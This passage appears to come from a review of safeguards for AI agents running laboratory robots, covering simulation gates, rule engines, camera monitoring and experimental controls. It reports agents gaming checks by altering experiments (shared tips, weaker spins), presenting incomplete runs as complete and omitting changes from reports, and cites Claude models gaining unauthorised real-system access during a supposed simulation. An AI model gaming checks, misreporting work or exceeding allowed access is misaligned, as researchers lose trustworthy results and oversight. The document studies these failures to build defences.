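That protects the centrifuge, but the weaker force may leave small particles floating in the liquid instead of settling at the bottom of the tube. In a given rotor, the time needed to bring down a particle is inversely proportional to the force, so a 30-minute spin would have to last 50 minutes at the lower setting. A researcher might extend the spin, find another rotor or decide that the small particles don't matter, but the rule engine only requires a number no higher than 15,000.

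Another script drew liquid from `buffer_x`, which wasn't on the list of available containers. The agent replaced it with `trough_1`, which was on the list. The rule engine can confirm that the trough exists, but somebody has to know whether it contains the right buffer. A third repair was much safer. The script tried to add liquid to a plate after sealing it, so the agent moved the sealing step to the end.

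Suppose a script for a Bradford assay on a full plate takes a fresh tip for each of the 96 samples and another for each dose of reagent. It needs 192 tips, but the deck has one rack of 96, so the simulator stops with an error. A good repair would add a second rack. Deleting `new_tip='always'` from both commands also clears the error, because the script then needs only two tips. Both versions pass simulation, but in the second, the samples contaminate each other through the shared tip.

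Repeated attempts give such repairs more chances to get through. Let f be the chance that one attempt fixes the script faithfully, and u the chance that it passes the check by changing the experiment. If attempts are independent and stop at the first pass, the share of scripts that end up as the wrong experiment after n attempts is

u / (f + u) × [1 − (1 − f − u)ⁿ]

With f at 30% and u at 10%, a single attempt fixes 30% of the scripts, lets through 10% as the wrong experiment and blocks the remaining 60%. After five attempts, 69% are fixed, 23% are wrong and 8% are blocked. The loop more than doubles the number of good scripts, but it also more than doubles the number of silent errors, because some scripts that would have stopped with an error now run the wrong experiment. If no faithful repair exists, perhaps because the laboratory lacks the right rotor, a script can pass only if the experiment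 is changed.

A safer loop limits what the agent may change without permission. In the Bradford assay, the agent could choose the deck positions or add a tip rack, but it would need permission to change a volume, a waiting time, the number of standards or the rule on fresh tips. The loop should then compare each repair with the structured protocol, even if the repair passes the device check, much as LabCompiler's firewall compares each revision with the original plan.

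### Runs that finish without following the plan

Little published data exists on how often agents make this kind of substitution in a wet laboratory. The best evidence comes from machine learning. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce published experiments on a computer. Their system completed 93% of 30 long runs, but only 13 of the 30 (43%) were free of faults. The table shows the faults in the other 17 runs, some of which had several.

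| Fault | Runs affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete run presented as complete | 16 | The agent tested one of three required configurations |
| Silent change to the plan | 6 | A pretrained model failed to download, so the agent trained one from scratch |
| Core method replaced | 5 | The agent looked up exact matches instead of generating answers |
| Experiment too small to test the claim | 4 | Simpler methods beat the one under study, reversing the paper's conclusion |
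| Correct results under the wrong labels | 2 | The checking software didn't recognise the names of the scores |

These faults are not equally serious. Wrong labels are a clerical problem, and many of the incomplete runs ended because the computer ran out of memory or time. The silent changes and replaced methods are more like the shared tip, because the agent worked around an obstacle and produced believable numbers from a different experiment. A laboratory agent short of reagent, tips or time might make similar substitutions, though the percentages can't be assumed to apply there. The system's own checks decided which runs were clean, and they may have missed other faults.

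Yu and colleagues try to prevent substitutions with a written contract that fixes the data, the essential parts of the method and the measures of success before the agent starts. If the computer runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink them from 256 to 64 pixels across. The contract works like locking the volumes in a Bradford protocol. It evidently didn't stop every departure, since more than half the runs still had faults.

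The team then removed one check at a time. Without the check on numerical results, the average score fell by only 0.7 points from 44.2. Without the check that compared the code and logs with the experiment's purpose, it fell by 5.5 points. A shortcut can also produce plausible numbers, so they are weak evidence that an agent followed the plan.

### Departures and obstacles that agents don't report

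Agents have also sometimes strayed from their instructions while controlling a real instrument, which Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) call "sleepwalking" in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*. They set agents 100 tasks involving an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine probe across it. The tasks covered the work from planning an experiment to analysing the results. Models that did well on written questions about materials could do badly at operating the microscope, and small changes in the wording of a request affected the results.

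The study first appeared in January 2025, so its success rates are out of date. This type of failure still matters because an unrequested movement can be a valid command, and a device driver will carry it out if it stays within the safety limits. To catch it, a program has to compare the commands with the ones the researcher approved.

An agent may change an experiment without reporting it. In some of the machine-learning runs that Yu and colleagues examined, agents reduced settings such as the number of passes through the training data to stay within the computer's limits, and did not mention this in their final reports.

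In a Bradford assay, an agent that can't find the file of serum dilutions might use last week's figures and report five concentrations without mentioning the substitution. Conventional software can guard against this by calculating a result only if it can read the dilution file for that run. It can also save the file's name and date with the results, so a researcher can see which figures were used.

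## Simulating the run before the instrument moves

A script can match its protocol exactly and still fail because of the state of the deck, for example if a reagent has run out or a lid is covering the plate. A simulator can catch these problems before the run, but only if it models the conditions that cause them.

### Three kinds of simulation

The simplest kind of simulator keeps a running record of volumes, as Shi and colleagues' translator does, but also tracks the remaining tips and the position of every plate and lid. It needs little computing and simulates a ten-minute incubation almost instantly.

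Geometric simulation adds three-dimensional models of the arm and pipettes, moves them along their paths, and checks for collisions and positions that the robot can't reach.

Physical and chemical simulation calculates how liquids flow, how heat spreads and how fast reactions run. It needs the most computing, and someone has to supply data such as reaction rates.

The table gives invented errors from the Bradford assay.

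| Kind of simulation | Error it can reject | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | The robot dispenses reagent onto a plate that still has its lid on | The arm hits the plate reader on its way to the deck |
| Geometry and collisions | The arm pushes the plate against the reader's closed door | The samples are five times too concentrated |
| Physics and chemistry | The reagent is still cold when the robot dispenses it | Someone has filled the reservoir with the wrong reagent |

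### The same code on a full and an empty trough

Nobody can tell from the code alone whether it is safe to run. Suppose a trough, or open reservoir, holds 3,000 µL of Bradford reagent, and the code uses 2,200 µL to fill eleven wells. The first run works. If someone then runs the same code on a second plate, the remaining 800 µL will fill four wells, and the robot will draw up air for the other seven.

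PyLabRobot, an open-source library for controlling liquid handlers, tracks volumes and tips within a single script. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, describe how Google extended this record in VERID, the software that checks its agents' commands. VERID maintains a digital twin, a software model that stays in step with the real equipment and its contents. The twin persists from one script to the next and covers several instruments. Every script must pass through a gate, a check that it can't skip:

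1. The agent looks up the current state of the bench, including the volume in each well and the number of tips left.
2. It writes a command block, a short program for one stage of the experiment, such as a dilution series.
3. VERID copies the twin and runs the block on the copy. It skips the waiting times and checks volumes, tips, clearances and incompatible chemicals.
4. If the block breaks a rule, VERID rejects it and the agent revises it. Nothing has moved on the real bench.
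5. If the block passes, the agent can submit it to the robot. In supervised runs, a person must also approve that exact script.
6. VERID checks the block again, this time against the latest state of the twin, and then starts the robot.
7. Information from the equipment updates the twin, so the next block starts from the new state.

The second check is necessary because the bench can change after the first one. A block might pass the first check while the trough holds 3,000 µL, but another block might use most of the reagent before the checked block starts. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

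Google tested the system with food colouring and water on a liquid handler with eight independent pipetting channels. In one case, an agent running on a preview version of Gemini 4 had to bring four dyes to set strengths and tried to lower all eight tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because eight tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent immediately revised its plan, using seven tips, which span 63.0 mm, to mix the dye and four tips at a time to take samples.

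A reviewer would have struggled to find that 0.8 mm problem in the script, because the dimensions come from the equipment descriptions. The new plan passed the simulation check, but dye clinging to the seven mixing tips later distorted the measurements, an effect the simulator doesn't model.

The ledger also helped the agent plan. Each trough could hold 15.7 mL, and the finished dye had to take up 12 mL. This left too little room to correct a strong dye just by adding water, so the agent planned to measure the dye's strength, remove some and dilute the rest. When communication with the equipment failed during the fourth dye, the agent resumed from that point, because the twin still recorded the first three as finished.

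These examples show that the gate can work, but Delley and colleagues don't report how many faulty blocks it stopped or let through.

### From cardboard to the real laboratory

Google's gate had a predecessor in software written for a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. Programmers there sometimes forgot the command that opens the glass door of a powder dispenser, and the robot arm broke the door. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes the software, which is designed to prevent such accidents.

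The team drew its rules from three months of recorded commands, existing scripts and conversations with researchers. Eleven rules apply to most laboratories, such as that an arm may not enter a device with a closed door and that a heater may not exceed its temperature limit. Four more are specific to that laboratory, including that any container going into the centrifuge must have a stopper.

RABIT intercepts each command and checks whether its preconditions hold. It can also simulate an arm's path, using boxes to represent the surrounding equipment. After the command runs, it reads the devices' states and stops the experiment if they differ from the expected states. Without the simulator, RABIT added about 0.03 seconds per command. The simulator added about two seconds, mostly because of its graphical display.

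Testing RABIT required the team to attempt dangerous moves, and a fault in the software could have wrecked an expensive instrument. The team therefore started in simulation, then used a cheap physical copy of the laboratory, with two educational robot arms and devices made from cardboard or toys. Systopia's *Robotic Arm Testbed*, from the university's computer science department, lists the trial tasks, in which one or two arms carried vials between stations for dosing, shaking and heating. The team tried RABIT in the real laboratory only after these two stages.

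A colleague acted as an inexperienced programmer and made 16 potentially unsafe changes to the scripts. RABIT caught eight at first. It caught 12 after revisions and 13 with the simulator added. The table shows four kinds of bug that it initially missed.

| Bug | Why RABIT missed it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms collided | The arms used separate coordinate systems, and converting between them left an average error of 3 cm | The team let only one arm move at a time or gave each its own space |
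| A vial in the gripper hit the platform and broke | RABIT ignored the size of the object in the gripper | The team added the object's size |
| An arm silently skipped an impossible move, which could make its next move unsafe | The arm reported no error | The simulator detected the resulting collision |
| An arm failed to pick up a vial and ran the rest of the experiment without it | The gripper had no pressure sensor, and no camera watched it | RABIT still couldn't detect it |

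RABIT caught 13 of the 16 bugs and raised no false alarms, but that detection rate probably overstates its performance on new bugs, because the team had improved it using the same 16. It caught all six bugs that could have broken expensive equipment, but only one of the three that would merely have wasted chemicals. Those priorities are sensible for preventing accidents, but they leave silent errors largely unchecked.

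In the real laboratory, one researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment to RABIT. Correcting the description took another four, partly because one position had a minus sign instead of a plus. After that, RABIT stopped every unsafe action that the researcher tried.

### A simulator that corrects the model's commands

Argonne's *PRISM* makes simulation part of writing the protocol. It starts with a planning loop in which one language model plays four roles: finding a published procedure online, planning the liquid handling, criticising the plan, and correcting it. The corrected plan goes back for more criticism, with up to three rounds of correction. The team compared this loop with a single agent that did everything in one pass.

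The main test was a form of PCR that measures the copied DNA by fluorescence. In one version, the prompt supplied the volumes and the well layout. In the other, the models had to work these out from the manufacturer's instructions, a few laboratory constraints and the total volume. The table shows how many of the biological, physical and formatting requirements each plan met.

| Model | Four roles, details given | Four roles, details open | Single agent, details given | Single agent, details open |
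|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 8 |

Leaving the details open generally made the plans worse. Across the five models, single agents met 80% of the requirements when they had the details and 48% when they didn't. With four roles, the share fell from 70% to 53%. The comparison is rough because the two versions had different requirements.

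Dividing the work made plans more accurate in only some of the tests of PRISM, although Hsu and colleagues, who built it, conclude that it improves accuracy. When the details were supplied, a single agent did at least as well as the four roles with every model. When the details were left open, dividing the work raised the scores of GPT-5 and the two Claude models but lowered those of both Gemini models. The four roles did produce a more coherent plan for Cell Painting, a longer procedure that stains different parts of a cell.

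GPT-5's perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because *PRISM* used one of GPT-5's own plans as the reference, although a biologist had approved it. Some of the other models' failures concerned only the required wording of the steps. Still, repeated criticism didn't reliably fix their plans. GPT-5 reached a correct plan in all four settings, Claude Opus 4.1 in one and the other models in none. Some plans got worse as the models added redundant steps or changed correct actions.

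In the next stage, a model turns the plan into commands for the liquid handler, the robot arm and the other machines. Conventional software checks that each machine and command exists. The commands then run in a 3D simulation of the laboratory, which reports collisions, missing plates and unreachable positions in plain English. If there is an error, the model uses the message to try again.

Five of the six models in this test left out the commands to open the plate reader and the thermocycler (which heats and cools the samples) before the arm inserted the plate. GPT-5 got the commands right the first time. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected every instance of the mistake after one error message, so they passed on the second simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the instance in the message and needed three simulations to pass.

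The protocol from the sixth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also passed simulation on the third attempt, but it never removed the seal from the plate before the reading. The simulator accepted this because an arm can put a sealed plate into a reader without hitting anything, and a researcher had to point out the mistake. Newer models may include the steps for the doors and the seal, but a simulator that checks only movement would still accept a protocol that left the seal on.

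Hsu and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check its own commands without the simulator, in a harder task with two plates. The model found that both plates would end up in the reader, and then that its first fix blocked another position. It corrected both problems and declared the protocol ready, but the arm would still have hit closed doors, and the commands turned a plate the wrong way. The trial shows that self-review can miss physical faults. It doesn't measure how much simulation helps, because the team ran it only once and didn't give the model the same task with the simulator.

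One PCR protocol then ran from start to finish on the real robots without human help. The test wells produced a strong signal, the controls stayed at baseline, and the readings were consistent with those from a manual run. The Cell Painting protocol ran only in simulation. A researcher still reviews every protocol that passes, because a model might change the science while correcting a movement.

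### Liquids, heat and reactions

PRISM's simulator does not simulate liquids. *MATTERIX* (Darvish, Sohal and colleagues, 2026) adds liquids, powders, heat and simple chemical reactions to a simulation of laboratory robots, and compares some of the results with real experiments.

In one task, a robot arm poured water from one beaker into another. The simulated robot poured an average of 61.3 mL out of 100 mL, and the real one poured 59.6 mL out of about 102 mL. The averages were close, but the real amounts varied more, with a spread of 7.9 mL compared with 4.4 mL in simulation. This agreement may be enough for planning a pour, but it is poor evidence of how a pipette will deliver 10 µL of serum.

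The simulation was less accurate for a reaction that produces iodine, which turns a starch solution dark. The colour appeared sooner in the simulation than in the real beaker. An agent that relied on the simulation to choose a waiting time could have measured too early.

An inaccurate model can also make a good run fail in simulation. In one simulated pour, the beaker fell off the table because the virtual table was the wrong size, but the real robot completed the task.

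MATTERIX doesn't yet simulate gases in reactions, and it depends on chemists to supply reaction rates. Before it could test the ten-minute wait in a Bradford assay, someone would have to measure how quickly the dye binds protein. Checking the code against a minimum waiting time would catch a wait that is too short with much less work.

### Formal operating limits

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a more mathematical way to write safety rules. It borrows the operational design domain from self-driving cars, meaning the set of conditions in which a system may operate. If x stands for the current state of the laboratory, including its temperatures, pressures and volumes, the permitted states are

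C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

Each cᵢ represents one limit. For a heater that must not exceed 60 °C, c could be T − 60, where T is the temperature. At 45 °C this gives −15, which is allowed.

A heater that is warming quickly may overshoot even if it is still below the limit. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds control barrier functions, which slow a system down as it approaches a boundary. If h = 60 − T is the remaining margin, a common form of the rule is

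dh/dt ≥ −γh, which here means dT/dt ≤ γ(60 − T)

With γ at 0.1 per minute, the heater may warm up to 2 °C a minute at 40 °C, but only 0.5 °C a minute at 55 °C. If an agent requests faster heating, the controller substitutes the closest permitted command. This protects the equipment, but slower heating may change the experiment, as BioProAgent's weaker centrifuge spin could.

*Safe-SDL* also handles each operation as a transaction, like a transfer between bank accounts. The system records the request, locks the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the result against the limits, carries out the operation and confirms the outcome. The lock stops another agent from changing the equipment between the check and the action. VERID addresses the same problem by checking twice.

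*Safe-SDL* reports no experiments of its own to test these proposals. It cites benchmarks in which language models overlooked laboratory hazards, which are a good reason to want safeguards but don't show that these ones work. It also describes a case in which a simulation predicts that adding a catalyst all at once would raise the temperature to 300 °C, so the agent switches to adding it slowly. The description names no reaction and includes no measurements, and a note at the end leaves "empirical deployment results" to future versions.

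*Safe-SDL* presents *UniLabOS* (2025), a laboratory control system, as an example of its principles. *UniLabOS* runs real equipment, including a liquid handler and an organic synthesis station, and it can simulate a sequence of commands to look for collisions. But a successful run with *UniLabOS* does not test *Safe-SDL*'s transaction, because the two papers use the acronym CRUTD for different things. In *UniLabOS*, it stands for create, read, update, transfer and delete, which are operations on the record of materials. In *Safe-SDL*, the last three letters stand for undergo simulation, test and do.

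Delley and colleagues drew on *Safe-SDL* when they gave VERID limits on container volumes, clearances, shaking speeds and chemical combinations. Their experiments used only dye and water, which hardly tested the rules on hazardous chemicals.

### When the twin no longer matches the bench

A gate can apply every rule correctly and still release a bad command if its record of the bench is wrong. Liquid evaporates or stays behind in tips, and people move plates without updating the software. Each discrepancy may be small, but it remains in the record as the run continues.

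Suppose a trough starts with 11,200 µL of Bradford reagent, and each run of eleven wells uses 2,200 µL according to the twin. After four runs, the twin shows 2,400 µL left, enough for a fifth. But if evaporation and wet tips remove an extra 3% per run, 2,136 µL remains. The fifth run passes the gate, but its last well gets about 70 µL instead of 200 µL.

A safety margin helps, and one of PRISM's prompts requires the model to prepare at least 10% more of each reagent than calculated. With the same margin, the gate would require 2,420 µL here and block the fifth run. Measuring the liquid is better, because a margin covers only errors no larger than expected. Many liquid handlers can detect the surface of a liquid with a tip, so the software could correct the recorded volume before each run.

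*UniLabOS* updates its record of a transfer together with a check that the physical movement took place. *Safe-SDL* suggests restricting the laboratory's operations when predictions and observations keep disagreeing. Both approaches depend on suitable sensors. RABIT compared the expected and actual states after every command, but it couldn't detect a missing vial when no sensor measured whether the gripper was holding one.

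### Confusing test mode with live mode

PRISM uses the same control software for the simulated and the real laboratory and changes only the connections to the robots. This makes the test realistic, because the software handles commands and errors the same way in both. However, a wrong setting could send a trial command to a real arm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a similar mix-up outside the laboratory, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that their instructions described as a simulation without internet access.

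A laboratory therefore shouldn't rely on telling an agent which mode it is in. It can put the simulator on a separate network with no route to the instruments, so a trial command can't reach them even if the agent or a programmer makes a mistake.

Simulated readings can be mistaken for real ones without triggering an error. Suppose a simulated plate reader returns made-up absorbances so that the rest of a Bradford assay script can run, and the script saves them in the folder for real readings. The analysis software will fit a line through the standards and report five protein concentrations for serum that the robot never handled. If the plate reader's driver writes the instrument's serial number into every real file, the analysis software can reject any file without one.

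## Physical faults that the code does not show, and wrong data that returns to the agent

A liquid handler can follow correct commands in the right order and still deliver the wrong amount of liquid, for example because a tip touches the floor of a well or dye clings to the inside of the tip. Checks on the plan, the code and the simulated run come too early to catch these faults. If nobody catches them afterwards, the agent will use wrong data to plan its next experiment.

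### A dilution that stayed too strong

Delley and colleagues describe two such faults in runs that had to pass VERID's simulation gate. In one run, an agent had to measure how the absorbance of four food dyes changes with concentration. It wrote a script for a two-fold serial dilution, in which the robot mixes liquid from one well with an equal volume of water in the next, then does the same with the mixture. Each of the 11 steps should halve the concentration.

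The script used the default pipetting height, which put the tips at the very bottom of the wells. The robot mixed each well by drawing up and releasing 100 µL five times at that height. The plate reader showed that the red, green and yellow dyes became only 1.4 to 1.5 times weaker at each step, and the blue dye 1.6 to 1.8 times weaker. Repeat series of the same dye also differed widely.

The agent blamed insufficient mixing. The mixing was poor, but the agent hadn't found the reason, and more mixing at the same height might not have helped. A human operator watched a video of the plate filmed from the side and found two causes. Dense dye was staying at the bottom of the wells, where the tips picked it up again, so each transfer carried forward 68% to 70% of the dye instead of 50%. Some tips also sat slightly lower than others and pressed against the well floor, which partly blocked their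 openings.

In the revised script, the tips stayed 1.5 mm above the floor. The robot mixed by drawing up liquid near the bottom and releasing it near the surface, four times per column. Each step then weakened the dyes by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99, and repeat series of the same dye differed by no more than 0.02.

Small errors build up in a serial dilution because the robot makes each well from the previous one. If every step dilutes the liquid by a factor d, the concentration after n steps is

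cₙ = c₀ / dⁿ

The table applies this formula to the intended factor, a typical faulty one and the two ends of the corrected range.

| Dilution per step | Concentration after 4 steps | Concentration after 11 steps | Error in the last well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (intended) | 1/16 | 1/2,048 | None |
| 1.45 | 1/4.4 | 1/60 | 34 times too concentrated |
| 1.92 | 1/13.6 | 1/1,307 | 57% too concentrated |
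| 1.99 | 1/15.7 | 1/1,938 | 6% too concentrated |

Even the corrected script could therefore leave a large error at the end of a long series. Preparing each solution directly from the stock keeps errors from accumulating, but the smallest volumes are then harder to pipette accurately.

Suppose a robot used the faulty method to dilute serum for a Bradford assay. Eleven steps should reduce the protein concentration from 36 mg/mL to about 18 µg/mL, but the faulty method would leave it at about 600 µg/mL. The wells would turn far bluer than the strongest standard, and someone would probably notice.

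A short series of standards is more dangerous. Suppose the robot starts at 25 µg/mL and dilutes four times. The software records the standards as 25, 12.5, 6.3, 3.1 and 1.6 µg/mL, but the wells contain 25, 17.2, 11.9, 8.2 and 5.7. If colour rises in proportion to protein, a straight line still fits the plot of colour against recorded concentration fairly well, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). A correctly prepared serum sample with 12 µg/mL will appear to contain 7.7.

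The one clue is the line's absorbance at zero protein, which should be close to zero after the software subtracts the blank. Here it would instead match the absorbance of a well with nearly 6 µg/mL. A high R² would not reveal the problem, but a simple program could check for it.

### The channel that looked faulty

The other fault came from the run in which the agent mixed each trough of dye with seven of the robot's eight tips, because all eight wouldn't fit. When the robot later filled a plate, the wells filled by channel 8, the pipette not used for mixing, had 28% to 47% lower absorbance than the others. This happened with all four dyes, so channel 8 seemed to be delivering too little.

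The agent stopped the experiment and designed a test in which each channel had to put 12 µL of green dye into a well, and the agent varied which tips had mixed the trough beforehand. Some values in the table are calculated from the percentage differences that Delley and colleagues report.

| Tips that had mixed the trough | Absorbance with those tips | Absorbance with the dry tip or tips |
|---|---|---|
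| None | – | 1.58 on average for all eight channels |
| Channels 1 to 7 | About 2.25 | 1.63 for channel 8 |
| Channels 2 to 8 | About 2.2 | 1.58 for channel 1 |

When the agent swapped the channels, the low reading moved from channel 8 to channel 1. Channel 8 had been delivering the right amount, and the other seven had been delivering too much. Mixing the trough had coated the inside of their tips with concentrated dye, which then washed into the wells. This added about 4.9 µL, or roughly 41%, to each 12 µL dose.

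The same coating also explained why a 24 µL dose did not contain twice as much dye as a 12 µL dose. With 4.9 µL extra in each, the ratio is 28.9 to 16.9, or 1.71, which is 14.5% below the expected 2.

Repeating the original run could not have revealed the cause. A reading contains the true value, a bias that stays the same from run to run, and a random error. If the random errors are independent and have a typical size s, the average of n readings has an error of about

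bias ± s/√n

Averaging a hundred repeats cuts the random error to a tenth but does not change the bias. Repetition would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain here, because seven channels would have agreed and channel 8 would have differed every time. If the laboratory had then recalibrated channel 8 to deliver 41% more, all eight channels would have been wrong by the same amount.

If one pipette channel fills all three wells of a sample in a Bradford assay, the three readings may agree closely even if that channel delivers too much. Spreading the wells across different channels reveals such a fault, but not one that all the channels share.

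A person found the cause in the dilution case, but the agent found it in this one, after a person had decided which problem to pursue. Google's team chose both cases as demonstrations, so they don't show how often agents diagnose physical faults correctly.

### Watching the tip with a camera

The low-cost Opentrons OT-2 has no built-in sensor to detect whether a tip has drawn up liquid, so Setty and colleagues pointed a webcam at the robot to check. Their AEGIS system also checks code against assay rules.

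For each well, AEGIS takes four images of the tip: as it draws up liquid, as it travels, as it dispenses and after it has finished. It then uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that compresses data into a few common patterns. The team built these patterns from 26 normal transfers. AEGIS reconstructs each new set of images from them and calculates

anomaly score = ‖x − x̂‖²

where x is the list of pixel values and x̂ is the reconstruction. An unusual transfer should reconstruct poorly and get a high score. The developers don't need to collect examples of every possible fault.

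The team planted 36 faults and scored each plate with patterns built only from the other plates. AEGIS caught 23 of them.

| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Tip releases only 25% of the liquid | 3 of 3 |
| Tip releases 50% | 2 of 3 |
| Tip releases 75% | 1 of 3 |
| Other partial releases | 11 of 15 |
| Tip releases nothing | 5 of 6 |
| Air bubble in the tip | 1 of 6 |

AEGIS flagged 64% of the 36 faulty wells in the test and 60% of the 10 normal ones, so an alarm was almost no evidence of a fault. Setty and colleagues report that 79% of the alarms were correct, but 78% would have been correct if AEGIS had flagged every well, because 36 of the 46 wells were faulty.

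Ten normal wells are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and the problem may lie mostly in the threshold, which was set on one normal well per plate. Across all possible thresholds, AEGIS had an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that a randomly chosen faulty well would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one about 80% of the time. The scores therefore help distinguish faulty wells from normal ones, although the chosen threshold separated them poorly.

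The live version sets its threshold from the first six wells of each run. It sends images of suspicious wells to Claude Opus 4.7, which decides whether to pause the robot. In another mode, the model examines every well after the first six. The team ran each test five times.

| Planted fault | Liquid | Model sees suspicious wells only | Model sees every well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial release | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
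| Partial release | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial release | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested |

Detection failed almost completely with water because the camera had to find a clear liquid inside a clear tip. The model also paused one run unnecessarily at a normal well of water. Examining every well raised the estimated cost of a 96-well plate from $1.63 to $10.33. It still didn't help when the tip had drawn up nothing, since a tip that was never filled looks the same as one that has emptied properly.

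The Bradford assay would be hard to monitor with this camera. The brown reagent is easy to see, but the standards and the diluted serum look like water. The 10 µL doses also require a small pipette, and AEGIS caught only 31% of planted faults with the OT-2's 20 µL pipette.

The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a faulty transfer. Collecting the images took 4 seconds and running the model took 5.5. The system spent the rest of the delay waiting for a point in the script where the robot could pause, which in these tests was when it dropped the tip. If a script uses one tip for several wells, the robot may reach the next well before the pause takes effect.

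More expensive robots can measure pressure instead. Hamilton's machines record the air pressure in each pipetting channel as the liquid moves, then compare the curve with the expected curve for that liquid. Tecan's machines combine pressure measurements with electrical sensing of the liquid's surface. Both methods can work with clear liquids. Setty and colleagues put the price of such machines at $100,000 to $300,000, but didn't test the machines against the camera.

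Pressure sensing also has limits. Google's dilution and carryover faults both occurred on a Hamilton robot. A tip coated with dye may still draw up and release a normal volume, so its pressure curve could look normal even though the well receives too much dye.

### Rehearsing with dye

Google's team used food dye and water because they are cheap and a plate reader can measure how much dye reaches each well. Before using valuable samples, other laboratories can run the complete script with dye and correct any wrong volumes.

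To rehearse a Bradford assay, a technician could put the same dye solution in every standard and serum tube and fill the reservoir with water. All ten wells that receive dye should have about the same absorbance. If the code gives the serum wells 12 µL and the standards 10 µL, the serum wells will be about 20% darker. The dry tips in Google's test varied by 1.4%, so a 20% error would be easy to see, but a 1% error could be hidden by the normal variation between tips.

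This arrangement wouldn't reveal a tip that carries liquid from one tube to the next, because every tube contains the same dye. A second rehearsal could alternate strong dye with plain water, so that any colour in the water wells would reveal the carryover.

A dye rehearsal is most useful when the robot uses the same tips, heights, speeds and plates as in the real run. Even then, dye doesn't behave exactly like a biological sample, because serum can foam and thicker liquids drain from tips more slowly. Dye also can't show whether the Bradford reagent is too cold or someone will later put the wrong liquid in the reservoir. Before using an irreplaceable biopsy, a laboratory could follow the dye run with a full assay on a cheap protein such as BSA.

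### A false success in a binding screen

Rehearsal can catch a fault before the experiment, and controls help researchers decide afterwards whether to believe the data. In the invented Bradford case with faulty standards, a technician could include a separately prepared BSA solution with a known concentration of 12 µg/mL. If the software reports 7.7 µg/mL, the calibration is faulty.

The control has to be independent of the possible fault. If the control were the second standard from the faulty series, recorded as 12.5 µg/mL, the software would report about 14 µg/mL. That might be close enough to 12.5 to pass a loose check, even though the well contains 17.2 µg/mL.

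Google's search for molecules that bind the protein myoglobin shows how much a control can change a conclusion. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short DNA strands that fold into shapes that can bind a protein. In each of the three main rounds, people tested a pool of roughly 600 to 1,450 designs. They attached myoglobin to magnetic beads, added the DNA, washed away the loose strands and sequenced those that remained. A design that became more common after the wash had apparently bound myoglobin.

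A strand can also remain because it sticks to the bead or to proteins in general. The team therefore tested the same pool on bare beads and on beads coated with other proteins. The next table compares the raw results with those that took the controls into account.

| Round | Designs at least twice as common after the wash | New myoglobin designs that bound after correction for bare beads | Specificity for myoglobin |
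|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 10.2% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 3.7% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 29.9% | 33.5% | 72.4% |

The raw percentages cover the whole pool, so only their trends can be compared directly with the next column. By the raw measure, the second round looked almost twice as good as the first, but the corrected success rate fell by nearly two-thirds.

The second round's cross-check also showed poor specificity. Of the 89 designs that bound myoglobin, the agents had intended 72 for other proteins. Designs for other proteins bound myoglobin 13.9% of the time, compared with 9.3% for designs meant to bind it.

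An analyst agent worked out the cause from the sequencing counts. Of the unwanted binders, 97% were G-quadruplexes, compact folds that form in DNA rich in the base guanine. Their strong negative charge helps them stick to many surfaces. For the third round, the agents moved 72% of the myoglobin designs to other shapes, and 184 of 549 new designs bound after correction.

Subtracting a fitted bead-control signal made sense for myoglobin, but the agent found that it would have created false positives for thrombin, the other main target. The agent instead proposed a rule that compared each design's binding to beads with its binding to thrombin.

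News coverage simplified these events. In 张's account, the controls came only after the apparent success, but the first round already included bare beads.

The third-round recovery is encouraging but not fully confirmed. None of the 53 random DNA strands passed the test, which is good evidence against widespread false positives. But none of the four published myoglobin aptamers bound either, so the team had no working positive control for that protein. The eight designs that the team tested one at a time were all for thrombin, not myoglobin. Two operators repeated the third round separately and agreed on about 90% of the initial results for myoglobin, but they used the same method, so a bias in it could have affected both sets of results.

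### How wrong data shape the next plan

An agent that relied on the raw counts would have had good reason to design more G-quadruplexes. Cutts and colleagues saw this problem with a simpler program, a classifier they trained on early results before subtracting the bead signal. It learned to associate runs of guanine with success, and its predictions on later pools tended to be the wrong way round.

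The effect can grow quickly. Suppose an agent fills each new round with copies and variants of the designs that seemed to work, and sticky designs pass an uncontrolled test r times as often as the rest. Then

odds that a design is sticky after n rounds = starting odds × rⁿ

If 20% of the designs are sticky at first and r is 3, their share rises to 43%, 69% and 87% over the next three rounds. The reported success rate also rises, even if none of the designs binds the intended protein. Setty and colleagues describe the result of such silent failures as "corrupted data that compounds".

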